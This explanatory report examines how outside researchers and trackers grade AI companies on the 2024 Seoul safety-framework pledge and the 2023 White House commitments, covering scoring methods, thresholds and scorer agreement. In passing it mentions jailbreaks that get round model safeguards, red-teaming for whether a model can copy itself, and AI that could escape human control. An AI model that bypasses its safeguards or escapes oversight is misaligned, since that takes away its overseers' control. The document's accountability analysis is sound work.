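The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had no published framework either. Yet in August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai may well have an internal limit, and it acted more cautiously here than some companies with a framework might have. But outsiders can't tell how dangerous a model would have to be for Z.ai to keep its weights private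 permanently.

### What the frameworks contain

When the companies signed in 2024, one commentator thought the pledge was close to the best available but complained that people paid almost no attention to the content of existing frameworks (*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*). METR and the AI risk management organisation SaferAI have since read those frameworks closely.

In December 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Fewer include the elements at the centre of the Seoul pledge. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Without that commitment,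 a company could pass a dangerous model because its testers hadn't tried hard enough.

SaferAI's researchers, Stelling and colleagues, graded the same twelve companies. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted areas:

- identifying risks;
- analysing and evaluating them;
- treating them with safeguards;
- governing the whole process.

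For each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework didn't mention the subject, to 100%. "We will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. The table shows the companies' overall scores beside METR's findings on the three elements that the Seoul pledge most plainly requires.

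| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
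| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the pledge's twenty signatories had all three elements in writing at the end of 2025, and one of them, Anthropic, has since removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

METR credits xAI with conditions for halting deployment, but the wording is weak. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promises only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". No company scored above 50% for a clear policy of stopping when safeguards fall short, though ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they make decisions about development and release. Executives usually make those decisions. At OpenAI, for instance, the company's leadership has the final say,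 including on whether to accept any remaining risk.

Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI and xAI gave figures, but these differ widely. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company gave a probability, so a reader can't tell whether it would tolerate a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster or only one in a million.

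These scores measure companies' written frameworks, which may be better or worse than what the companies actually do. The researchers deliberately set a high standard, taken from industries with decades of practice, so 34% is less damning than it would be in a school exam. The ranking is less certain than the finding that scores were low overall. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, although other scorers, who consider more than written commitments, put Google DeepMind well ahead.

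### Two thresholds for the same danger

Suppose companies A and B have both promised to stop at "intolerable" biological risk. Each asks 100 people with basic scientific training to use its new model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the hard steps in making a weapon. Company A calls the risk intolerable if more than 50 people succeed. Company B calls it intolerable if its model helps over 10 more people succeed than the best model already available does.

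| Successes with the new model | Successes with the best existing model | Company A's rule | Company B's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 40 | Release | Release |
| 42 | 10 | Release | Stop |
| 55 | 52 | Stop | Release |

If companies A and B each have a new model that scores 42, and the best existing model scores 40, both can release. The models are equally dangerous, and both companies have kept their commitments. A third company that signed the same pledge but set its limit at 20 would have had to stop. If there were no good rival model, B would have to hold back a model that A could release, even though the model would be no more dangerous than before.

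Company B's rule also loosens over time. If B and a rival both use it, B can release a model that scores 50, the rival can release one that scores 60, and B can then release one that scores 70, without either company crossing its threshold.

Real frameworks differ in a similar way. One of OpenAI's thresholds, as quoted by METR, compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline. Meta's threshold applies when a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it depends on what else is available. The real thresholds are also less precise than those in the example. OpenAI's refers to "meaningful" help, and Anthropic's 2025 version referred to a model that could "significantly help" people with basic training. If 42 people succeeded, managers at either company would still have to decide whether the model's help met the threshold. Stelling and colleagues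 gave eight of the twelve companies scores of 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds.

### The case for letting companies write their own rules

In 2024, the companies knew far more than governments did about what their models could do and how to test them. If a government had written a biological-risk threshold that May, it could easily have chosen a poor measure, and twenty companies would then have worked to pass a bad test. The signatories cited "the evolving state of the science" as a reason their approaches might change. Microsoft similarly defends thresholds described in words in its framework, because they leave room for different models and contexts while understanding is still developing.

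Letting each company write its own rules also lets the industry try several approaches at once. Some of the best came from companies that few people consider leaders in safety. For 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regarded as leading in capability. Naver commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Nvidia commits to regular safety drills, and G42 to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Companies further from the frontier might find bold promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out, which may explain some of these commitments.

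Good practice emerged but didn't spread very far. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The signatories promised to "take into account emerging best practice", but a company can keep that promise by reading a rival's framework and deciding not to copy it.

The companies' greater expertise explains the gap better in risk analysis than in governance. In risk analysis, even a company that adopted every leading provision would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed to do better may not exist yet, and a government official in 2024 would have had no better way than a company to estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. In governance, the equivalent score is 75%, but the median is 20%, even though banks and nuclear operators have used risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Setting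 up an internal audit requires no new science, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on it.

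## Scoring companies on the White House commitments

SaferAI and METR graded companies' written safety frameworks. Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford took on the harder task of grading how far the sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments had kept them. They put a first version of their paper online in August 2025 and published the final one in a conference's proceedings that October. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

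### From eight promises to 480 judgements

The researchers broke the eight promises into 30 indicators, or narrow yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the pledge. The three questions on red-teaming, for example, are whether the company red-teams with its own staff, whether it does so with outside experts, and whether the testing covers every risk the pledge lists. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators took 480 judgements.

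A company got one point if the researchers found enough public documentation to show it had done what the question asked, and zero otherwise. They chose yes-or-no scoring because narrow questions leave less room for subjective judgement, though they accept that it loses information.

The scoring counted only what a company had deliberately published about itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. This rule was meant to be fair, because it lets a company control its own score by deciding what to disclose. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades also drew on news reporting and a survey of the companies, according to Axios.

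The researchers first collected the main documents for each company by hand, including blog posts, model cards, research papers and product policies. They then ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each question, and checked the pages it linked to. They reviewed hundreds of documents but concede they may have missed some, because companies take old pages down or bury important ones deep in their websites.

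Questions about a particular model applied to the company's flagship on the cut-off date, which was o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic, and Phi-4 for Microsoft. These scores describe models that the companies have long since replaced.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. When they disagreed, all four researchers discussed the case and settled on a final score. A longer September 2025 version of the paper gives a reason for each score. This level of openness is unusual and lets anyone recheck the scores.

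### One question, from pledge to score

One indicator asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, so the researchers had to decide what "empowers" means.

Wang and three colleagues settled on two tests. The company has to name such a team explicitly, and its documents have to indicate that it gives the team adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Their definition of the word is still somewhat ambiguous, because the main text gives this rule but the detailed criteria in the longer version ask for "sufficient resources and authority". A company with a large, well-funded team that can't block anything would pass under the main text and fail under the detailed criteria.

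Google and Inflection received the point. Google's trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before products launch. Inflection's safety team could block malicious users and add safeguards, according to a policy the company published in 2023.

The other fourteen got zero, including the two companies with the highest overall scores. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. Anthropic had named safety work as a company-wide goal, which doesn't show that any particular team has power. Microsoft had a responsible AI council, Cohere a Responsibility Council, Apple a Responsible AI team and Adobe a team of AI ethics engineers.

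Some of these zeros partly reflect wording. The White House wrote "trust and safety", so it was reasonable to look for a team of that kind, but a company can give the same work to people with a different title. The scores don't show whether anyone at OpenAI, which got a zero, could stop a harmful product, or whether reviews at Google, which got a point, have ever changed a launch.

### The scores

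OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before. The median was 50.0%.

Some companies got points for things they didn't do. The watermarking commitment covers audio and visual content, and eight companies got all four watermarking points by default because they had no flagship model that produced either. Amazon got one of its four points the same way, because its Nova models didn't produce audio. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these companies satisfy the questions only vacuously.

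The last column of this table recalculates each company's score without the questions it passed by default.

| Company | Published score | Watermarking points by default | Score without those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 0 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 4 | 76.9% |
| Google | 76.7% | 0 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 0 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 1 | 65.5% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 0 | 66.7% |
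| IBM | 53.3% | 4 | 46.2% |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 4 | 42.3% |
| Salesforce | 50.0% | 4 | 42.3% |
| Cohere | 43.3% | 4 | 34.6% |
| Adobe | 36.7% | 0 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | 36.7% | 4 | 26.9% |
| Palantir | 36.7% | 4 | 26.9% |
| Scale AI | 36.7% | 4 | 26.9% |
| Stability AI | 36.7% | 0 | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% | 0 | 13.3% |

The average falls to a little under 50%, and some companies change rank. Inflection and Stability AI tied at 36.7%, but Inflection got four of its eleven points for not generating images or sound. Cohere drops from above Adobe to below it. Cohere had earned four points from watermarking alone, as many as Apple earned across all eight commitments. Apple did have an image model and hadn't shown that it labelled the images.

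The scores also vary a lot from one promise to another, as the averages in the longer version show.

| Promise | Questions | Average score | Hardest question | Companies that passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Does testing cover every listed risk? | 2 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Does it share non-public information with government? | 2 |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% | Does it have an insider-threat programme? | 1 |
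| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | Has it set up a new bounty or prize? | 4 |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | Does it mark generated audio? | 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Does it report severe-risk evaluations? | 5 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Does it empower trust and safety teams? | 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | Does it help citizens understand AI? | 0 |

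According to the published paper, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on model-weight security: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The paper gives the average score for this promise as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes from how Palantir is scored. Each company was judged on three questions, so 48 points were available. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned eight points between them, which is 17%. The table in the longer version also gives Palantir all three points by default, because the researchers didn't think it developed frontier models, and this raises the total to eleven points, or 22.9%. Only the 17% average is consistent with Palantir scoring zero.

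Abstracts by Wang and colleagues give slightly different overall averages of 52%, 53% and 54%. The 53.3% given here comes from the results section of the final published version.

The weighting matters more. Each question counts equally, so a promise's share of the total depends on how many phrases the researchers took from it. Public reporting is worth seven points, while weight security is worth three. A company gets as much credit for describing what its model can do, which it would want to advertise anyway, as for red-teaming the model against every risk on the White House's list. If each promise counts equally instead, the average score drops to 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

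### How often the scorers agreed

Before any discussion, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. They say a core source of the disagreements was the pledge's ambiguous wording and doubt about how it applied to each company. Some companies' documents were also much more detailed than others, which led to further disagreement.

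Raw agreement makes scorers look more consistent than they are, because some matches happen by luck. Two people who answered every question by tossing a coin would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

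A kappa of 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The study doesn't report a kappa, so the estimate that follows is this reference's own.

Suppose each scorer awarded a point 53.3% of the time, the same as the final average. By chance, both would award a point in 0.533 × 0.533 = 28.4% of cases, and both would withhold it in 0.467 × 0.467 = 21.8%. Chance agreement is therefore about 50.2%, which gives:

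kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

Chance alone would have produced about 241 matches between the scorers. They matched on the equivalent of 122 of the remaining 239 judgements, or about half.

The main weakness of this estimate is its assumption about how often each scorer awarded a point, but that assumption doesn't affect the result much. If both had awarded one 60% of the time, kappa would be 0.49. Under a common rule of thumb, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement, and 0.61 or above counts as substantial.

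A promise is checkable if two informed people would agree on whether it was kept, and the two scorers come close to being such people. They worked from the same documents and had helped to design the study, yet they disagreed on about one in four judgements. A company's lawyer and a campaigner would probably disagree more often. But the study gives a single agreement rate for all 30 questions, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the pledge's wording and how much from thin documentation.

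The 117 disagreements, about seven per company, also make the top of the ranking less certain. OpenAI finished one point ahead of Anthropic and three ahead of Microsoft, so the order could have changed if the four researchers had settled a few cases differently. Apple's last place is much more certain, because it finished seven points behind the next-lowest company.

### Easy marks for vague promises

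When a pledge was unclear, the researchers gave companies the benefit of the doubt. To apply the same baseline to every company, they awarded points for constructive steps even if the company was also doing something that worked against the pledge.

For example, to earn the point for protecting children, a company had to work with organisations that fight child sexual abuse, such as the non-profit Thorn or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Meta got the point because it works with both. Yet Wang and colleagues themselves point out that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

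Encryption also protects users' privacy, and in the same sentence of the pledge, companies promised to advance privacy. Meta got the privacy point as well. The White House didn't indicate which promise should take priority when the two conflict, and the researchers didn't have to decide, because they counted only steps that supported a promise.

The criterion also narrowed the promise of "protecting children" to addressing sexual exploitation. Eleven of the sixteen companies passed. A company that had worked hard to make its chatbot safe for young users but had done nothing about exploitation could have scored zero.

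The researchers scored companies much more strictly where the White House had been specific. In the eighth commitment, companies promised to help citizens understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI. The researchers required a sustained initiative covering all four, and no company passed. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description mentioned only AI's capabilities.

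Red-teaming followed the same pattern. The pledge lists the risks testers should cover, and the researchers required companies to test for all of them. Amazon and Meta had tested for a range of dangers but failed because there was no evidence that they had tested whether a model could copy itself or what it could do with tools.

So a single partnership was enough to keep a vague promise, while a multimillion-dollar programme fell short of a specific one. The researchers had little choice, since it's hard to fail a company against a standard nobody has set. But a high score on one promise and a low score on another may reflect how the White House wrote them more than how the company behaved. Executives who expect this kind of scoring also have a reason to ask for looser wording in the next pledge.

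The researchers had written criteria but didn't always apply them consistently. To get the point for reporting limitations, a company had to describe limitations specific to its own models. Google passed with a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI's document on o1 described several safety challenges. OpenAI still failed because the document wasn't "a comprehensive description", which the criterion didn't require.

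The scores for limiting access to model weights have a similar problem. Cohere failed because it had described limits on access to its cloud infrastructure, which the researchers said wasn't the same as limiting access to weights. Google passed based on a document about how it protects its production services in general. Each error affects only one point, and nobody has shown that the errors favour any one company, but such errors are to be expected with a kappa of about 0.5.

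### Half marks for keeping a promise

The researchers' method lowered some scores too. In the fourth promise, companies agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their models, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". (A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who responsibly reports a flaw.) Either option would keep the promise, but Wang and colleagues turned them into two separate questions.

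Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta added AI systems to bounty programmes they already ran. Each got one point out of two, losing the other for not starting a new programme. Inflection, which had no existing programme, piloted one and also got one point.

On a plain reading of the pledge, all five kept their promise. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI passed both questions, which brings the total to eight of the sixteen companies if either option is enough. That is still a poor result, but it is well above the 34.4% in the paper.

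The "or" in the White House commitments was clear, so this error came from the scoring. Splitting commitments into small questions makes them easier to score, but it can also misstate what the companies agreed to.

### What a zero means

Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep its other promises without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a company got a zero, the same score as one that had done nothing.

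The longer version's table of scores contains 224 zeros. Of these, 184 (82%) are on promises that a company could have kept in private. The other 40 are on public reporting, where a company that says nothing comes close to breaking its promise.

Even the 40 need careful interpretation. Eleven of them are for failing to report safety evaluations that cover severe risks, such as help with weapons. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published the results of safety tests, but none of those tests covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. However, the companies had agreed to report only the evaluations they ran, so a company that hadn't run any tests on weapons had none to report. It may have broken its separate promise to red-team for those risks.

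For the rest, a lack of public evidence is more informative when a company would have gained by publicizing what it had done. A bug bounty attracts few reports if hardly anyone knows about it, so companies have a strong reason to announce one. When the researchers found no sign of a bounty, the company probably didn't have a significant one.

The eleven zeros on weight security are weak evidence that the companies' security was bad. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sell insider-threat detection or closely related services, but they scored zero because they hadn't clearly said that they used such measures to protect their own models. It would be strange if none of them did. Meta had said that it intended to detect insider threats, but had published no evidence that it was doing so. It also lets people download the weights of its Llama models, so it has fewer secrets to protect.

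A point is limited evidence, because it rests on the company's word. Anthropic got one for protecting its model weights based on a 2023 document describing controls it was putting in place. The researchers couldn't check whether it had finished, and they didn't claim they could. Eight signatories had also published their own accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with those accounts. Meta, for example, counted its public model documentation as information sharing, but the researchers gave points for that commitment only for information that wasn't already public.

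The researchers offer two replies to the objection about disclosure. First, the companies made these promises publicly, with a lot of attention, and say they support transparency, so it's fair to judge them on what they disclose. Second, at least one company passed each of the three questions on weight security, which suggests that the others could have disclosed as much without helping thieves.

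This is a good defence of scoring companies on disclosure. A company that asks the public to trust it because of a promise should expect people to ask for evidence. But a zero is still ambiguous, because a company that deserves criticism for its silence may have done the work. The 53.3% is best read as the share of the White House promises that an outsider could confirm from the companies' own documents, according to the researchers' criteria. The share the companies kept could be higher or lower.

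### Whether the pledge changed anything

Suppose every score were right. The study still couldn't show that companies did these things because they had promised to.

Some of the work that earned points began long before the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused it. Salesforce got its point for protecting children for its role in a task force on child sexual abuse material, based on a 2019 Thorn document. Meta got two points under the eighth promise for a climate research partnership and a deep learning course, both of which it had described in 2022.

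Companies had other reasons to do much of the rest. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to customers wanting to know what they are buying. Many had also signed other pledges that overlap with the White House commitments. Anthropic lists all its commitments beside what it has done about them on a web page that the researchers praise. A single risk assessment on that page can count toward the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. Nobody could say which of the three led to the assessment, or whether Anthropic would have done it without any of them.

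The differences between groups of companies are also inconclusive. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The researchers think the first group more likely scored higher because its businesses fit the commitments better from the start than because it had longer to comply. It signed only two months earlier, and both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. The White House had approached the companies that were already working on these problems, or at least on the kind of model that the commitments covered.

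The gap between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier AI, is even larger. Its six members at the time, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Membership itself earned each of them two points for information sharing, but removing the two questions that awarded those points only shrinks the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it must come from something else. The members were mostly large companies with big research teams, which publish a lot of documents regardless of what they have signed.

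A better test would compare each company before and after it signed, or signatories with similar companies that never signed. The researchers could do neither because they scored every company once, at the end of 2024. But the companies signed at three different times, and most of the documents are dated, so someone could check how many points were given for something a company first did after signing. For example, if Apple's record improved after July 2024 while the records of companies with unchanged commitments did not, that would be some evidence that the pledge had worked.

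Some of the points would still count under this check. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to pass the question on sharing information with government, because each had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to its new models before and after release. They made those agreements in 2024, a year after promising to work toward sharing information with governments. The timing is consistent with the pledge having made a difference, but both companies also had commercial and political reasons to want a good relationship with the US government.

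## Other trackers and what each can see

Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what the companies chose to publish. Other trackers (people and organisations that publicly record or grade whether companies keep their commitments) have tried different kinds of evidence. They have sent companies questions, convened an expert panel, built public scorecards and, in one case, worked inside a company for eleven weeks.

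| Way of checking | Evidence | Who judges | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the companies | Their replies, sometimes with insiders' accounts | Journalists and campaigners | Anything a company leaves out of its reply |
| Expert grades | Public documents, news reports and a survey | A panel of outside experts | Whether the companies' own statements are true |
| Small independent scorecards | Mostly public documents | One person or a small group | Anything that happens after the updates stop |
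| Inside review | Private data and staff interviews | Evaluators the company lets in | Every company that doesn't let them in |

### Asking the companies

In July 2024, a year after the first White House pledge, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to keep it. The magazine concluded that red-teaming and watermarking had improved, but the companies hadn't become meaningfully more transparent or accountable. Merve Hickok, an expert on AI and democracy who lectures at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw "some good practices" in how the companies treated their own products, according to the school, but thought the companies were "nowhere near" good enough on governance and people's rights.

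Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a newsletter article from about the same time, draws heavily on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws, as they had promised, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and cases where a model helped with misuse. OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models.

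Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on this promise. OpenAI may have widened its bounty programme in the meantime, but the two assessments also used different criteria. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had a bounty that covered AI, while Stein-Perlman looked at what the bounty excluded.

Asking a company can also settle a question that documents leave open. Wang and colleagues had found no evidence that Meta tested whether a model could copy itself. When Transformer's reporter asked, a Meta spokesperson said the company didn't specifically test for this, but did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. The reply showed that Meta wasn't keeping a test secret and had a reason, good or bad, for thinking another test would do, neither of which a reader could learn from a score of zero.

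Some evidence reaches the public only because an insider talks. Transformer cites a Washington Post article in which a whistleblower described OpenAI rushing through a week of internal testing on its model GPT-4o, with the launch party planned before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI could truthfully have told any surveyor that it tested GPT-4o before release. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that even when companies claim comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders don't know the results or what the testers were looking for.

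The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, made a more formal attempt. On 18 December 2024 it began writing to companies that had signed the White House commitments, the Munich accord on election deepfakes, or both. It asked each company to reply by 16 January with a list of the specific actions it had taken, preferably under each numbered commitment. Amazon, Arm, ElevenLabs and Google were among those that answered, though Arm and ElevenLabs had to account only for the Munich accord.

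Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) came twelve days late and didn't follow the numbering. It is fairly specific about red-teaming and the invisible watermarks in Amazon's image and video models. But on security it describes how Amazon encrypts customers' data, when the White House promise was to protect the company's own unreleased model weights.

Google did go through the White House list item by item, but several of its answers describe related work rather than what it had promised. The first item under red-teaming is a $10 million fund for outside researchers. Under information sharing, Google listed signing the Seoul commitments, citing a new promise as evidence that it kept an old one. Under model weights, it described its general security framework and an industry coalition, but no insider-threat programme. Google may well have had one that the person writing the reply didn't think to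 mention. A follow-up question might have settled this, but the company would have been free to ignore it.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) covers the Munich accord, which 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed. It concludes that voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable rules and outside oversight.

### Grades from an expert panel

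The AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. The fourth edition, for summer 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape human control.

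These indicators are mostly files of evidence, unlike the yes-or-no questions that Wang and colleagues used. The institute's staff compiled them from company documents, test results, news reports and independent research available by 3 June 2026. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

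Seven outside experts then read the files. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert graded companies in the domains that matched their expertise, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Signed the Seoul pledge | Published a framework |
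|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Yes | No |

The index gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its tables but C+ in its text. On the American scale the institute uses, a C is worth 2.0 and a C+ 2.3, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of a C+. The C fits the other grades better, because every overall grade in the table matches its score rounded down. Rounding to the closest grade would give OpenAI a C+, but it would also raise Anthropic to a B- and xAI to a passing D-. Axios also reported a C.

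#### Credit for signing

One of the ten information-sharing indicators is devoted to the Seoul commitments and has a short entry for each company. According to these entries, Anthropic and Meta each signed the pledge, published a framework and have put most of it into practice. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also signed and published frameworks but are still implementing them. Z.ai and Mistral signed but published no framework, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed.

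No one has checked the difference between "substantially implemented" and "in progress", so readers can't put much weight on it. Anthropic's entry cites the company's own survey response. xAI didn't return the survey, and its entry gives no source.

Signing also helped companies in the separate domain for safety frameworks. Four of the nine companies had no framework to grade, so the institute's staff filled their columns with passages from pledges the companies had signed. Mistral's column, for example, quoted the sentence from the Seoul pledge that tells companies to set thresholds, while the columns for Anthropic and Meta described how those companies set theirs. For Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the staff used a Chinese industry pledge. According to a note in the file, these commitments were "just for reference", but the institute reports that the four companies got a higher score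 for signing them.

Mistral got credit for signing the Seoul pledge in the same domain where it had broken the pledge by not publishing a framework. The credit was evidently small, since Mistral and DeepSeek still got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, helped by some further credit for having dedicated safety teams. One expert dismissed the pledges as "generic". Still, a company with no framework and no signature would presumably have scored lower than one that signed and did nothing. If the aim is to hold companies to their word, the one that broke its pledge should score lower.

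#### What the experts can't verify

The institute's staff write that they can't independently verify companies' individual claims and "must assume" that official reports are truthful, which they call a significant limitation given the stakes. They left out some subjects for lack of evidence, including what companies spend on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues instead gave companies a zero where they disclosed nothing, but neither method shows which company's weights would be easiest to steal.

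The index is also harder to recheck than the White House study. Wang and colleagues published a reason for each point and how often their scorers agreed. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means everyone gave a C or half the panel gave a B and half a D. The experts disagreed about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, for example, where some found little to evaluate and others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

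A reader might also reject the weighting. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the overall grade, and no company got better than a D+ for it. Under information sharing, companies can earn credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A very careful company could lose marks because the executive running it considers such a ban misguided.

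The panel can consider what companies did as well as what they wrote, so it caught two problems that a scorer reading only the companies' own policies would have missed. Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, but the experts marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors.

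### Small independent scorecards

AI Lab Watch, the website that Stein-Perlman used for the findings in Transformer, was largely the work of one person. In May 2025, Stein-Perlman redid its scorecard from scratch. The new version scored companies by percentage in several categories, and readers could click on any row, column or cell to see the evidence behind it.

Stein-Perlman (2025), who created the scorecard, wrote of its percentages in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, "I don't feel great about the numbers," and said the site was mostly a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, it had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers said they also helped readers find where companies differed most.

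Another reader then asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the discussion answered. In the White House study, 50% means that a company passed half of the 30 questions. A percentage for "safety" has no such unit, so it can show that one company looks better than another but not whether either is good enough.

AI Lab Watch's main weakness is that it has not been kept up to date. The Future of Life Institute says the site was last updated on 15 September 2025, and a sister site on companies' safety claims stopped two weeks earlier. The institute still used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research for its 2026 grades, but its own staff had to add everything published since the last update. The scorecard still shows verdicts on safety rules that several of the companies have since rewritten.

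The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker has a narrower scope. It covers whether the sixteen original signatories published an adequate framework by 10 February 2025. The group announced its results nine days after the deadline, while the White House study appeared more than seven months after its cut-off date. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy.

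Even the six companies that had fully met the pledge got no better than a B-, because the group graded the quality of the frameworks as well as compliance. It found even OpenAI's and Microsoft's risk thresholds vague and incomplete. Grading quality is reasonable, but it means a company can keep its promise in full and still get a mediocre grade. A reader who wants to know who broke the pledge will find the answer in the component-by-component findings rather than the letter grades.

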